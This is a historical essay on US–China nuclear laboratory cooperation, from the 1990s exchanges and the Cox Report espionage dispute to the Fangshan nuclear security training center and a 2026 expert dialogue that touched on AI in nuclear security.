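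The Chinese hoped for more. When Hecker and four colleagues visited CAEP's main site at Mianyang that October, their hosts gave them a list of eight possible subjects for cooperation. It included shock waves, computational physics and laser fusion, which all interest weapons designers, especially in a country that expects to stop nuclear testing. Only one subject concerned proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material.

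The Americans found their hosts candid. But on October 7, during the same week, China exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur, which Hecker did not know at the time. He now cites a 2025 history in which Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, writes that the test demonstrated the main principles of a new generation of warheads.

Hecker wanted to start with basic science, as he had in Russia, because he thought it was the best way to build trust, but Washington allowed only work on nonproliferation and safeguards. He writes that most officials worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department also did not want the public to think the United States was helping China build weapons, as Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues report in *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford University critique of the later accusations.

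An interagency group chaired by the State Department decided what the scientists could discuss. Its other members came from the Departments of Energy and Defense, the arms control agency, the National Security Council and the White House science office. In 1995 the group approved work on the following subjects:

- protecting and accounting for nuclear material
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation
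- technology for monitoring nuclear materials and processes
- technical questions about monitoring the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions

It later added export controls. A steering committee with one member from each laboratory ran the program from day to day.

| | Work with Russia | Work with China |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The United States paid Russian institutes for labor and equipment | Each country paid its own costs |
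| Size | Over $170 million in fiscal year 2001 for nuclear material security | At its peak, about two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories |
| Basic science | Joint experiments from 1993 | Left out, although the Chinese had asked for it |
| Access at Los Alamos | Russian scientists worked inside the secure area | Chinese visitors could not enter secure areas, except the director's office for protocol |

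Suspicion of spying only partly explains these differences. Russia's nuclear complex, unlike China's, was in crisis and needed money. The Russians were also the Americans' equals in weapons science. By Hecker's figures, China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 1,054 by the United States. An even exchange of basic science would therefore probably have taught China more than it taught the Americans, even if both sides followed the rules.

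### What the exchanges produced

American and Chinese scientists began holding workshops in 1996 and started joint projects in 1997. In *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policymaking*, Hsu (1999) counts five major workshops and many smaller meetings in the first two years. Hsu worked at Sandia and had taken part in the program.

One of the workshops, in Beijing in August 1997, covered how weapons scientists help a government decide which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week, so the workshop cannot have shaped them, but it may have helped the people who had to apply them. A CAEP representative said afterward that its experts knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us". According to Prindle,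 the US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear program.

The Chinese also turned some work down. In 1996 the Americans proposed jointly analyzing seismic signals from mining in both countries, to help monitoring stations tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because it feared revealing information that others could use to work out the yields of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, because better knowledge of the rock at Semipalatinsk had allowed Lynn Sykes to recalculate the yields of Soviet tests going back to 1976.

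The program's largest project was a demonstration of nuclear material security at CIAE in the summer of 1998. Hecker and Hsu date it to June, but Johnston and colleagues say it was dedicated on July 21. Prindle, writing beforehand, also expected it in July.

The two sides set up a working system in a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. China supplied the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it. The United States supplied sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and software to keep track of the material. The aim, as at Sarov four years earlier, was to show officials and plant managers how the parts worked together. Scientists from CAEP and the three American laboratories also wrote a guide to the subject in English and Chinese.

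Late in 1998 the joint steering committee chose its next projects. They included using one of the demonstrated techniques at a Chinese nuclear fuel plant, and seismic work with the institute that had declined in 1996. Both would have gone well beyond a demonstration, but neither had begun when the program stopped.

### Guarding against spies

Marco Di Capua, a physicist who handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, describes the program's security in his chapter of the Stanford critique. Chinese visitors could enter selected unclassified areas with an escort. Livermore's counterintelligence staff checked the visitors' backgrounds in advance and advised the American scientists on how to avoid being drawn into revealing sensitive information.

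Americans traveling to China attended a briefing before they left and answered questions when they came back. They traveled as a group, booked their own hotels and brought their own interpreters. Even those who spoke Chinese used English. The US embassy in Beijing had to approve each visit.

Di Capua also lists risks that he says the organizers recognized from the start. One was that CAEP could use the meetings to identify American experts and technologies worth targeting. Another was that a mistake, "real or perceived", could end the program or a scientist's career. He published the list after both fears had been discussed publicly, so hindsight may have influenced it.

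### From the walk-in source to the Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese source walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a classified Chinese document that contained information about the W-88, a compact American warhead carried on Trident submarine missiles. According to Hecker, the source provided evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88 and at least some about seven American warheads in all. Notra Trulock, the Department of Energy's head of counterintelligence, became convinced that spying and poor security at the weapons laboratories were to blame, and the department opened an investigation called Kindred Spirit. The president's national security adviser learned of the matter in April 1996, and President Clinton learned of it in July 1997.

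In June 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether advice from American companies had improved China's missiles. The companies had helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets. The committee turned to the weapons laboratories only in October. Its five Republicans and four Democrats adopted the report unanimously on December 30. Johnston and colleagues count just 35 pages on nuclear weapons out of about 900 in the public version.

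In its public summary, which the Arms Control Association reprinted as *Cox Report Overview*, the committee stated as fact that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. It claimed the thefts covered every such warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, as well as the neutron bomb. It also said officials had kept other significant findings secret, so outsiders could not see all its evidence.

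The public version appeared on May 25, 1999. No member attached a dissent, but John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, issued a highly critical statement the same day, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*. The Arms Control Association quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman as saying two days later that China had "never stolen any nuclear secrets from any country, including America".

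On March 6, 1999, *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos and that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired the scientist, Wen Ho Lee.

Nine months later, prosecutors charged Lee with moving huge amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with espionage. They still persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail, arguing that his release would gravely threaten the nuclear balance. In 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. The *Times* admitted that year that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

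### Did China obtain warhead secrets by spying?

China probably did steal classified information about American nuclear weapons. The best evidence comes from a panel led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, which assessed the damage for the director of central intelligence. According to Hecker's summary of its April 1999 report, the panel concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, among them the W-88. This finding is more credible because the panel's members could see secret evidence and were willing to contradict the Cox committee on other points.

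China's denials are much weaker evidence, since any government would deny such an accusation. Johnston and colleagues add that China's ambassador in Washington claimed his country did no spying at all.

The Jeremiah panel and the Cox committee differed mainly over what China had gained. The panel thought the stolen information had probably sped up later Chinese work by showing designers which approaches to concentrate on. It judged that the designers had more likely used the information in their own designs than copied American warheads. It found no sign of the information in China's deployed weapons, but warned that it could help China put several warheads on one missile.

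The Stanford critics were more skeptical. They complained that the committee had never separated what China might have stolen from what it had developed itself or read in public sources. They also thought stolen information was extremely unlikely to give China a new generation of warheads without further nuclear tests, and China had signed the test ban in 1996.

But the source handed over the W-88 document in 1995, and China kept testing until July 1996, so its designers could have tested ideas from American warheads. Hecker believes Zhang's history of those last tests supports the panel, because it shows Chinese designers working systematically toward smaller and lighter warheads. Systematic work is equally consistent with some outside help, however, and Hecker accepts that nobody can tell from public evidence how much the stolen information contributed.

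### Did the secrets come from the laboratories?

Nobody has shown publicly that the exchanges leaked classified information to China. The Stanford critics point out that if the Chinese document contained nonpublic information, it would show that China had seen classified material, but not where the leak had happened. The Jeremiah panel could not determine whether China had acquired blueprints, or how much it had learned from spying and how much from contacts with scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks or its own research.

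The Lee case did not settle whether China had spied on Los Alamos either. Hecker writes that the accusations remain unproven after nearly thirty years. He still faults Lee, and says that calling his conduct mishandling understates years of "egregious security violations". The case showed that one employee could break the rules for a long time, but not that China had received anything from him.

### Did they pass through the exchange program?

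The W-88 information could not have leaked at the program's workshops, which began in 1996, because the source handed over the document in 1995. The dates do not rule out a leak during earlier contacts, including CAEP's visits to the laboratories in 1988 and February 1994, or leaks of other information later. But neither the committee's public case nor its critics' replies identify a secret that passed through any of these meetings.

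The committee's claim was more limited than much of the argument about it. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the main passages. The committee said that senior CAEP managers had visited American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It also said that meetings restricted to arms control still let Chinese visitors talk to American scientists outside the official sessions, and that this helped China choose people to target. Di Capua describes this as an accusation that the exchanges were a "pipeline" for secrets, which goes further than the passages he quotes.

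The committee's concern was reasonable. The program's own organizers had shared it, and the Americans had sent intelligence analysts to Lop Nur. An exchange can help a rival's spies even if everyone follows the rules. Hsu replies that arms control work mostly involves tracking materials and confirming that people follow procedures, so the risk of revealing anything sensitive was low and manageable. That is plausible for the workshops, but visitors might also have learned about the staff by socializing with them.

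The committee also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of scientific exchanges against their benefits. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had worked with Chinese scientists since the 1970s, wrote that the committee itself had listed losses without trying to balance them against gains. The Jeremiah panel also asked for a separate assessment of contacts between the laboratories, noting that these contacts might help with nuclear safety and nonproliferation. But China had begun canceling meetings two months before the panel reported.

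### Checks on foreign visitors

Government reviews found serious security problems at the laboratories. The Cox committee cited several critical reports by Congress's auditors when it criticized scientific exchanges and foreign visits, and it said that security and counterintelligence failed to meet "even minimal standards". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by the former senator Warren Rudman, found that the Department of Energy had a dismal record of resisting security measures and recommended moving the department's weapons work to a more independent agency. Later in 1999, the government created the National Nuclear Security Administration, a partly independent agency within the department.

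These criticisms applied to whole laboratories, and the exchanges with CAEP were only a small part of the laboratories' foreign contacts. A single physics facility at Los Alamos received about 1,000 outside researchers a year, including, by the late 1980s, scientists from several Chinese institutes. The Stanford critics say the committee did not clearly distinguish such non-weapons contacts from meetings between weapons specialists. Checks on visitors in general could therefore have been poor even if checks on CAEP's delegations were strict. The evidence that CAEP's delegations were strictly checked comes mostly from Di Capua, who had an interest in saying so.

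The Stanford critics also doubted that stricter visitor controls would address the most serious danger, which was an employee with legal access passing on secrets. A laboratory can keep foreigners out of secret rooms, but it cannot physically stop such an employee. The critics thought vetting employees mattered more, and they wanted strong protection for the most sensitive information instead of looser restrictions on everything.

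### How the program ended

The Chinese canceled first, before the *Times* article and Lee's dismissal. The committee's main conclusions became public in January 1999, and in February the Northwest Institute told the Americans that their seismic work would have to wait for a better time. CIAE postponed a visit by Department of Energy officials. Sha Zukang, who ran arms control at China's foreign ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia, saying that a Chinese official at an American weapons laboratory would only inflame feelings further.

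Congress and American agencies then strongly discouraged contact with the Chinese, and Beijing cut off the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with its Chinese counterparts on civilian nuclear energy, and CAEP scientists still met American academics unofficially.

The work with Russia continued even though, at about the same time, the Sarov laboratory was proven to have illegally bought American computers. The Chinese program collapsed although nobody had proved a comparable breach. The most likely reason for the difference is that stopping the Russian work would have left bomb material poorly guarded, while the Chinese program had so far produced only workshops, a guide and a demonstration. Di Capua himself says its benefits to national security were "just beginning". It therefore had few defenders when supporting it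 became politically dangerous.

### China's two conditions

By late 2003 relations between Washington and Beijing had improved, and Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote to General Qian proposing to resume cooperation. In January 2004, Hu Side told Hecker in Beijing that he supported the idea, but that Qian required a new letter stating that the laboratories' past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

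Brooks told Hecker that he could get the Bush administration to accept the word "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because officials still believed, after the Cox Report, that the United States could not have gained from the exchanges. Cox also remained well regarded among Republicans and had become chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, Brooks said the Chinese would have to get over it and think about the future. All of this comes from Hecker, and the officials who refused may have had other reasons.

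Qian would not give way either. According to Hu, the Cox Report had hurt CAEP as well as Los Alamos, and had hurt him and Qian personally. Chinese media had spread the accusation that China's advances came from stolen secrets, and much of the public believed it. Scientists who had spent their careers building the country's weapons found that even their relatives and friends thought they had copied the Americans.

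Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that the government held a ceremony to restore the scientists' reputations. A ceremony in September 1999 did honor 23 of them, although it was also part of the preparations for the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic.

Even with an acceptable letter, the two sides would have had trouble agreeing on what to work on. In July 2004 Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material security and related matters. CAEP's main job was to maintain China's weapons without testing them, so it wanted to cooperate on basic science. Hu thought they could do this without touching classified subjects, and said frankly that it would improve Chinese science at lower cost. Hecker's team at Los Alamos drew up a cautious list of topics, including computer modeling and the behavior of materials under sudden stress, with the benefits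 and risks of each. But the team needed approval for something closer to weapons work from a government that would not call the earlier, narrower program beneficial.

Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration put Qian's conditions in writing, although Obama had said during his 2008 campaign that he supported resuming the exchanges. American laboratories instead worked mainly with Chinese civilian bodies, and Pregenzer (2011) writes in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* that nuclear security cooperation between the two countries was still limited to civilian uses. Chinese officials told their scientists not to use the term "lab-to-lab". *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (Nextgov, 2014) reports that Zhang called in 2014 for the exchanges to resume with less sensitive work.

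CAEP had meanwhile found another scientific partner in Russia. Hecker cites Russian sources showing that the two countries' weapons laboratories began cooperating in 1992, and that a Russian team went to Mianyang in May 1993 to calibrate pressure sensors of a kind useful in developing nuclear weapons. He found little mention in these sources of nuclear security or export controls, the subjects that most interested the Americans. When CAEP sent medical supplies to Russia's weapons laboratories in June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, its president wrote that their cooperation was continuing.

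## What did the Center of Excellence near Beijing do, and what did it leave out?

General Qian's conditions did not apply to China's civilian nuclear bodies, and Americans worked with those bodies for more than a decade. The work began with a statement of intent and led to a large training center in Fangshan, a district on the edge of Beijing.

### Restarting on the civilian side

The US Department of Energy and the China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) signed the statement in Beijing in January 2004. Hecker describes it as an agreement to counter nuclear terrorism. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Abraham and Chairman of China Atomic Energy Authority Agree to Increase Cooperation* (2004) gives a wider list, including export controls, the protection of nuclear plants and the security of radioactive sources. The two agencies planned to work on these subjects mainly by exchanging information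 and training people, under a 1997 agreement on peaceful uses of nuclear technology that did not obviously cover weapons plants.

Hecker writes that his Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem. He says it took several visits, and accounts of the September 11 attacks and of the nuclear material the Soviets had left behind at Semipalatinsk, to change their minds. Hu Side, the former director of CAEP, seems to have needed less persuading. Hecker says Hu was already asking in January 2004 for help against possible terrorism at the 2008 Beijing Olympics.

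The first big joint project was a demonstration at CIAE, the civilian institute near Beijing. Hecker dates it to May 2005, but *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015), which officials from both governments helped write, dates it to October. According to Pregenzer, the two sides assessed the physical protection of two CIAE facilities, built an outdoor field for testing sensors, equipped a storage facility, and held workshops on finding weak points in a plant's defenses.

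The two countries shared the project's $6 million cost, according to UPI's *U.S. Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). The United States provided $900,000 worth of equipment and took some of it home afterward. Linton Brooks of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) told reporters that much of the work with Russia had been assistance, while China was more of a partner. American and Chinese scientists had held a similar demonstration at the same institute in 1998, but Brooks said that, as far as he knew, nobody had held one in China before. He may have been thinking of the scale of the new demonstration, or he may have forgotten the earlier program, which the US government now found awkward.

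For the Olympics, the two countries worked to secure radioactive sources, the sealed capsules of highly radioactive material that hospitals and factories use. A terrorist could scatter a source's contents with ordinary explosives, though it cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Hecker reports that the countries improved protection at 11 facilities on eight sites, which together held seven million curies of radioactive material, and removed thousands of sources from 13 sites. Pregenzer counts seven protected sites and adds that the Chinese government then asked for more upgrades and training. That request is better evidence than the speeches at joint ceremonies that China found the work useful.

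Hecker gives part of the credit to Du Xiangwan, then deputy head of CAEP. A senior weapons scientist could evidently help arrange civilian work while his own institution did not take part.

### Who built the center

President Hu Jintao committed China to building a center for nuclear security training at the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010. The US and China signed an agreement on the center on January 19, 2011, during Hu's state visit. Dave Huizenga, a senior official at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, said they had been training people in a small facility since 2005 and wanted to bring everything together in a larger one. The US Department of Defense's *Defense, Energy Experts Aid China's Nuclear Security* (2011) records that he expected the building to be ready by 2012. Construction did not start until October 2013, and the center opened on March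 18, 2016, less than two weeks before the last summit.

China did most of the construction and ran the center itself. The State Nuclear Security Technology Center (SNSTC), part of CAEA, was responsible for building, operating and maintaining the site, and hired its own staff to write and teach the courses. NNSA supplied instruments for measuring nuclear material and certified samples for calibrating them, and helped with the first courses, according to *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016).

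Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* names four American laboratories that contributed equipment and expertise: Sandia, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also contributed both. UPI (2016), citing a South Korean news agency, reported that Russia had contributed too.

How the two governments split the cost is less clear. Huizenga mentioned only a cost-sharing arrangement. An unnamed American official told The Washington Times (2013) that the United States would spend $10 million on a building in Beijing, and the Energy Department had no immediate comment on the figure. If it is roughly right, the American share was small compared with what the United States had spent on similar work in Russia.

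### What the center teaches

The site resembles a small campus for people who guard and account for nuclear material. It has a dormitory, an exhibit hall, a firing range, a simulated bunker and a mock nuclear processing plant. In its laboratory, staff can analyze nuclear samples and test whether security equipment survives heat, cold and damp. Pregenzer, who worked at Sandia, wrote that the designers based the equipment-testing facilities largely on Sandia's own.

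Sandia's staff also advised on the alarms, barriers and procedures for the mock plant. They used a method called performance-based design, which judges a security system by whether guards can stop an attack in time. Suppose thieves set off an alarm at the outer fence and then need 12 minutes to break into a vault and escape. Guards who arrive in nine minutes will catch them. But if the only alarm is on the vault door, the thieves might need only five minutes after setting it off, and the same guards will arrive too late. The plant could fix this with a sensor farther out, a stronger vault or a guard post closer in. A designer who only checked that the plant had guards, a vault and an alarm would miss the problem.

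The mock plant lets trainees practice such cases. Huizenga gave the example of learning how a guard should respond to an alarm on the fence around a storage site. Yaegle and colleagues list courses on guard forces, physical protection, material accounting, computer security and transport. Thorpe (2026), a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, adds courses on intercepting smuggled material and says the trainees come from across the Asia-Pacific region. The center was also meant for meetings between American and Chinese experts, who had held more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges by the time it opened, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016).

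### Why the arrangement exposed so little

The center posed little counterintelligence risk, mainly because it held little that either country wanted to hide. An American advising on the alarms around a mock plant does not learn where China stores its plutonium or how many guards protect it. The staff were Chinese and the partner agency was largely civilian, so Americans had no reason to ask for access to a weapons site.

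The two governments also did not have to negotiate inspections, because the agreement was about sharing good practice and China had made no promise that the United States needed to check. At Fangshan, unlike at the Russian weapons plants, American officials could simply walk around the facility they had helped to equip.

The Americans did reveal some of their own methods. Chinese specialists visited a range of American facilities to see how they protected and accounted for nuclear material, according to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang (*Continuing and Expanding US-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security*). Sandia taught a method that the Energy Department uses at its own sites. But a method is much less sensitive than the details of a particular site, such as how fast the guards respond and which doors are weak. Someone planning a theft would want those details, and an instructor can leave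 them out by teaching with invented numbers.

Critics objected more to who would benefit than to what the Americans revealed. They told The Washington Times that plants involved in making Chinese weapons would use American equipment and training. A White House spokeswoman replied that the center would play no part in securing China's weapons. Two years earlier, however, Huizenga had said he hoped that defense personnel would benefit indirectly as good practice spread. The two statements are compatible, but the critics had a point, because people trained at the center could take what they learned to weapons plants even if the center itself had no role there.

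That was not necessarily bad, since Americans also benefit when Chinese plutonium is better secured. John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, raised a stronger objection. He argued that China could afford its own security, and that the center was of little use unless it helped the United States learn about China's nuclear material and its control of its weapons. The design that had made the center acceptable to both governments prevented this.

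### What the Americans could not see

China's military holds most of the country's weapons-usable material and all of its warheads. Soon after the center opened, Zhang (2016) wrote that the defense laboratories and plants had not formally taken part in any of the recent exchanges. The United States and China had not discussed direct cooperation on the security of military sites since 1999. American experts could therefore teach people how to find weaknesses in a plant's defenses without knowing what weaknesses China's most important plants had.

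Hecker nevertheless believes that good practice reached those plants. He thinks CAEP benefited from working with CIAE, and concludes that three decades of cooperation "greatly enhanced" security at all Chinese nuclear sites. But elsewhere in the same essay he writes that the Americans do not know how much the defense complex adopted, because they lost their direct connection to it after the Cox Report.

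The more cautious statement fits the evidence better. Zhang plausibly argues that the lessons could spread because CAEA is responsible for nuclear material in both the civilian and military sectors and can carry practices from one to the other. He also says some people from defense facilities attended the joint activities, though in 2016 he wrote more carefully that individuals from some Chinese nuclear institutions had "reportedly" taken part in workshops. But a guard commander could attend a course without his plant installing new sensors or checking its plutonium more often. Neither Hecker nor Zhang describes a specific improvement at a military site, and Zhang himself expected the indirect benefits to be limited.

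The Americans did keep one unofficial channel to China's weapons scientists. After moving to Stanford University in 2005, Hecker organized workshops with Hu Side and staff from CAEP's institute in Beijing. They discussed how to analyze the risk of nuclear terrorism, how to trace intercepted material to its source, and how far North Korea's weapons program had advanced. After 2013 China severely restricted its participants' foreign travel, so most of the meetings took place at Stanford's center at Peking University. The workshops gave the Americans a good idea of how Chinese specialists thought about nuclear risks, but could not show them how well China guarded its own bombs.

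### How official participation ended

American participation in the center's work faded over several years, whereas the 1990s exchanges had collapsed within weeks during a spy scandal. No public announcement appears to mark the end of that participation. On March 31, 2016, Obama and Xi Jinping pledged to continue cooperating on nuclear security after the summits ended, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. vow to boost nuclear security cooperation* (2016). Official work continued in 2018, when the two countries jointly removed weapons-grade uranium from Nigeria, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2019) reports. By July 2026, strategic competition had "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026).

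In December 2016, Congress began adding conditions to the Pentagon's threat-reduction money for China. Under a provision now in the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must commit the money in half-yearly installments and report to Congress at least 15 days before each one. The reports must state whether China has taken steps to arrest Li Fangwei, whom American prosecutors indicted in 2014, and to disrupt his part in spreading weapons technology. They must also cover any Chinese exports that help other countries build nuclear missiles.

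The law put a condition on this Pentagon spending in China but did not ban it. It is stricter with Russia, where the Pentagon cannot spend such money after fiscal year 2015 unless Congress specifically authorizes it. The condition did not cover the Energy Department, which led the American work on the center. The condition alone cannot explain why that work stopped, although it gave officials a regular reason to ask whether China deserved the money.

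The wider relationship was also worsening. In 2019 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had helped equip the center, stopped funding a separate series of unofficial talks with China on nuclear policy after spending about $5 million over 15 years. CGSR (2020), a research center at the Livermore laboratory, attributes the decision to falling Chinese participation and American frustration that China would not agree to official talks. The COVID-19 pandemic then prevented even unofficial expert meetings at Fangshan until January 2024.

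The defense act for fiscal year 2025 added another restriction, barring the use of federal funds to support access to American weapons laboratories by certain people from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *What Do the National Defense Authorization Act & Continuing Resolution Mean for DOE?* A year later, Congress told the Energy Department to set up a group of specialists to protect employees traveling abroad for laboratory exchanges from foreign spies, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Meanwhile, a House committee accused the department of collaborations that had helped China's weapons programs, in a report that Hecker thinks sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

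None of these measures forbids an American expert from teaching a course in Fangshan, but they probably made approving one politically riskier. Thorpe similarly argues that in diplomacy generally, when relations are bad enough, officials find it hard to discuss even subjects they agree on because outside disputes intrude. That seems the most likely explanation here, but without a date for the last official exchange, nobody can say which dispute or decision mattered most.

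The center stayed open because China ran it. SNSTC still trains people there, and American experts still visit, but without the US government's involvement.

### The July 2026 meeting

NTI, SNSTC and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have held a dialogue on nuclear security since 2018. They call it Track II, meaning that the participants are experts who do not speak for their governments, although one of the Chinese organizers is a state body. On July 28 and 29, 2026, they met at the center and discussed the use of AI in nuclear security, the protection of new kinds of reactor, and international rules.

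Thorpe reports that the participants discussed AI models that could help plants test their defenses against more realistic threats, keep better track of nuclear material, particularly in transit, and manage their data. NTI also lists detecting intruders as a possible use. The participants worried that attackers could use AI to damage critical systems, that operators could come to rely on it too heavily, and that an AI error could cause a security failure.

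The experts agreed that humans must stay involved at every stage when a nuclear facility uses AI. They also recommended giving the International Atomic Energy Agency the money and authority to govern such uses, and providing AI safety training for countries that are developing nuclear programs. The experts could not commit either government to these recommendations, and both accounts of the dialogue come from an organizer with an interest in showing that it works.

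The delegations exchanged analyses and discussed them, but neither account mentions them testing an AI system together. Some of the uses they discussed would be difficult to test jointly at a real plant. For example, to find gaps in a plant's defenses, a model would need details of the plant's guards, alarms and vaults. The mock plant at Fangshan had allowed both countries to keep those details to themselves.

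## Did the programs leave lasting habits of verification?

American and Chinese experts still meet at Fangshan, although the American government no longer takes part. Whether remaining activities like this count as a lasting habit depends on the definition, which people who praise these programs rarely give. By a strict definition, which is fairly easy to check, a habit has lasted if people continue a practice after the money, the founders or the good relations behind it have gone.

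To judge whether the programs left lasting habits, we can ask whether the governments are still legally bound to allow the practice, whether technicians still carry it out, and whether specialists from the two countries still deal with each other. Only the 1988 experiment aimed at verification, so for the Russian and Chinese programs the technical practice to check is mostly the protection of nuclear material.

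| Program | Legal duty | Technical practice | Working contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 experiment and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty | In force, but unused since 1992 | Seismic lessons passed to the later test ban; on-site yield measurement stopped | Led into the laboratory work with Russia |
| Russian laboratories | Most agreements lapsed or ended between 2013 and 2016 | Largely unknown | Official contacts mostly stopped in 2014; some unofficial talks continued |
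| Chinese laboratories in the 1990s | None | Little public evidence | Broke off in 1999; some resumed unofficially |
| Center near Beijing | None | China still runs the training | Unofficial visits and talks |

### The threshold treaty after 1990

The protocol of June 1990 gave each country detailed rights to measure the other's explosions on site, but the two countries rarely used them. Teams from the former Soviet Union monitored one American test in 1991 and another in 1992, and then testing stopped, according to a history of the Pentagon's treaty inspection agency (Willford 1997, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*).

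American teams never got to monitor a Soviet test, because the last one came seven weeks before the treaty took effect. Lewis (2018) places that test at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. In June 1991 Moscow announced two more tests, at Semipalatinsk, and Washington said it would send teams. But that autumn Mikhail Gorbachev declared a one-year moratorium, and the Americans canceled their plans.

Monitoring a single test took months. For the 1991 test, called Hoya, 23 Soviet inspectors arrived in Nevada in late June to oversee drilling for their equipment. Most went home a month later, and five stayed to watch the remaining preparations. Those five left four days before the explosion on September 14, and the team came back afterward to collect the data. The public learned only that the yield was between 20 and 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Shakes Las Vegas*.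 The inspection went ahead even though hard-line Communists tried to overthrow Gorbachev while it was under way.

The legal obligations remain in force even though testing has stopped. In the mid-1990s the inspection agency's brochure *A New Era in Arms Control* described the testing treaties as "not active," but the agency stayed ready to lead and escort monitoring teams and kept a small office in Las Vegas for that purpose. The United States is still a party to the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

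The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) notes that President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons testing in October 2025. If nuclear explosions follow, the protocol should still entitle Russia to measure at least one a year on site. But a specialist who was 35 at the last such measurement is now almost 70, and both countries would probably have to relearn much of the work.

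The treaty therefore passes the legal test, but this has been easy because neither government has had to admit foreign inspectors to a nuclear explosion since 1992. Nobody knows whether either government would still admit them.

### What the later test ban took over

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network exists anyway. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that certified stations increased from three in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011, out of more than 300 planned. Some stations are in places where the United States could not easily put its own instruments.

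This network is probably the best example of a verification practice that has continued without a binding treaty or good relations between the main powers. The 1988 experiment played only a small part in this. It and the threshold treaty mostly contributed knowledge of how to estimate an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) says that close cooperation under the threshold treaty gave the two countries a shared understanding of that relationship at their test sites, after a long dispute. It adds that the experience helps experts work out how small an explosion the newer network can detect.

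For an explosion of magnitude 4.0, Sykes's formula for Shagan River gives a yield of about a quarter of a kiloton, while the Nevada formula of Evernden and Marsh gives slightly more than one kiloton. Both formulas are based on much larger explosions, so neither figure is reliable, but the gap shows why a monitoring network needs data on the local rock.

Other sources of knowledge mattered at least as much. After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers gained access to archives of seismic recordings made in Central Asia, relatively near the Semipalatinsk test site. According to the National Academy of Sciences, they found 26 nuclear explosions at the site that distant stations had missed or nobody had recognized, most of them smaller than a kiloton. The joint experiment had measured only large explosions, so it could not have supplied that information.

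The American cable method was the most expensive and most disputed part of the 1988 experiment, and it had the least lasting influence. It had no obvious place in the new system, because under a complete ban no host announces an explosion for foreigners to measure. On-site inspectors would instead search for traces of a hidden explosion, and only once the treaty was in force.

American and Russian specialists extended their cooperation to this new kind of inspection. In October 1998 they met at Snezhinsk, one of Russia's two weapons design centers, for a tabletop exercise. Each country invented a suspicious seismic event and played the host while the other played the inspectors. The Russians claimed their event was a blast at an open-cast mine, and the Americans attributed theirs to an accident at a coal mine.

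Both teams of inspectors found the simulated nuclear explosion, but they searched differently. The Russians assumed the host's maps were incomplete and surveyed the whole area from the air. The Americans mostly trusted the maps and went straight to the features that looked odd. The teams also discovered that they read parts of the treaty differently. The Americans had planned to make short flights for days or weeks, which a Russian evaluator said no country would tolerate over its territory.

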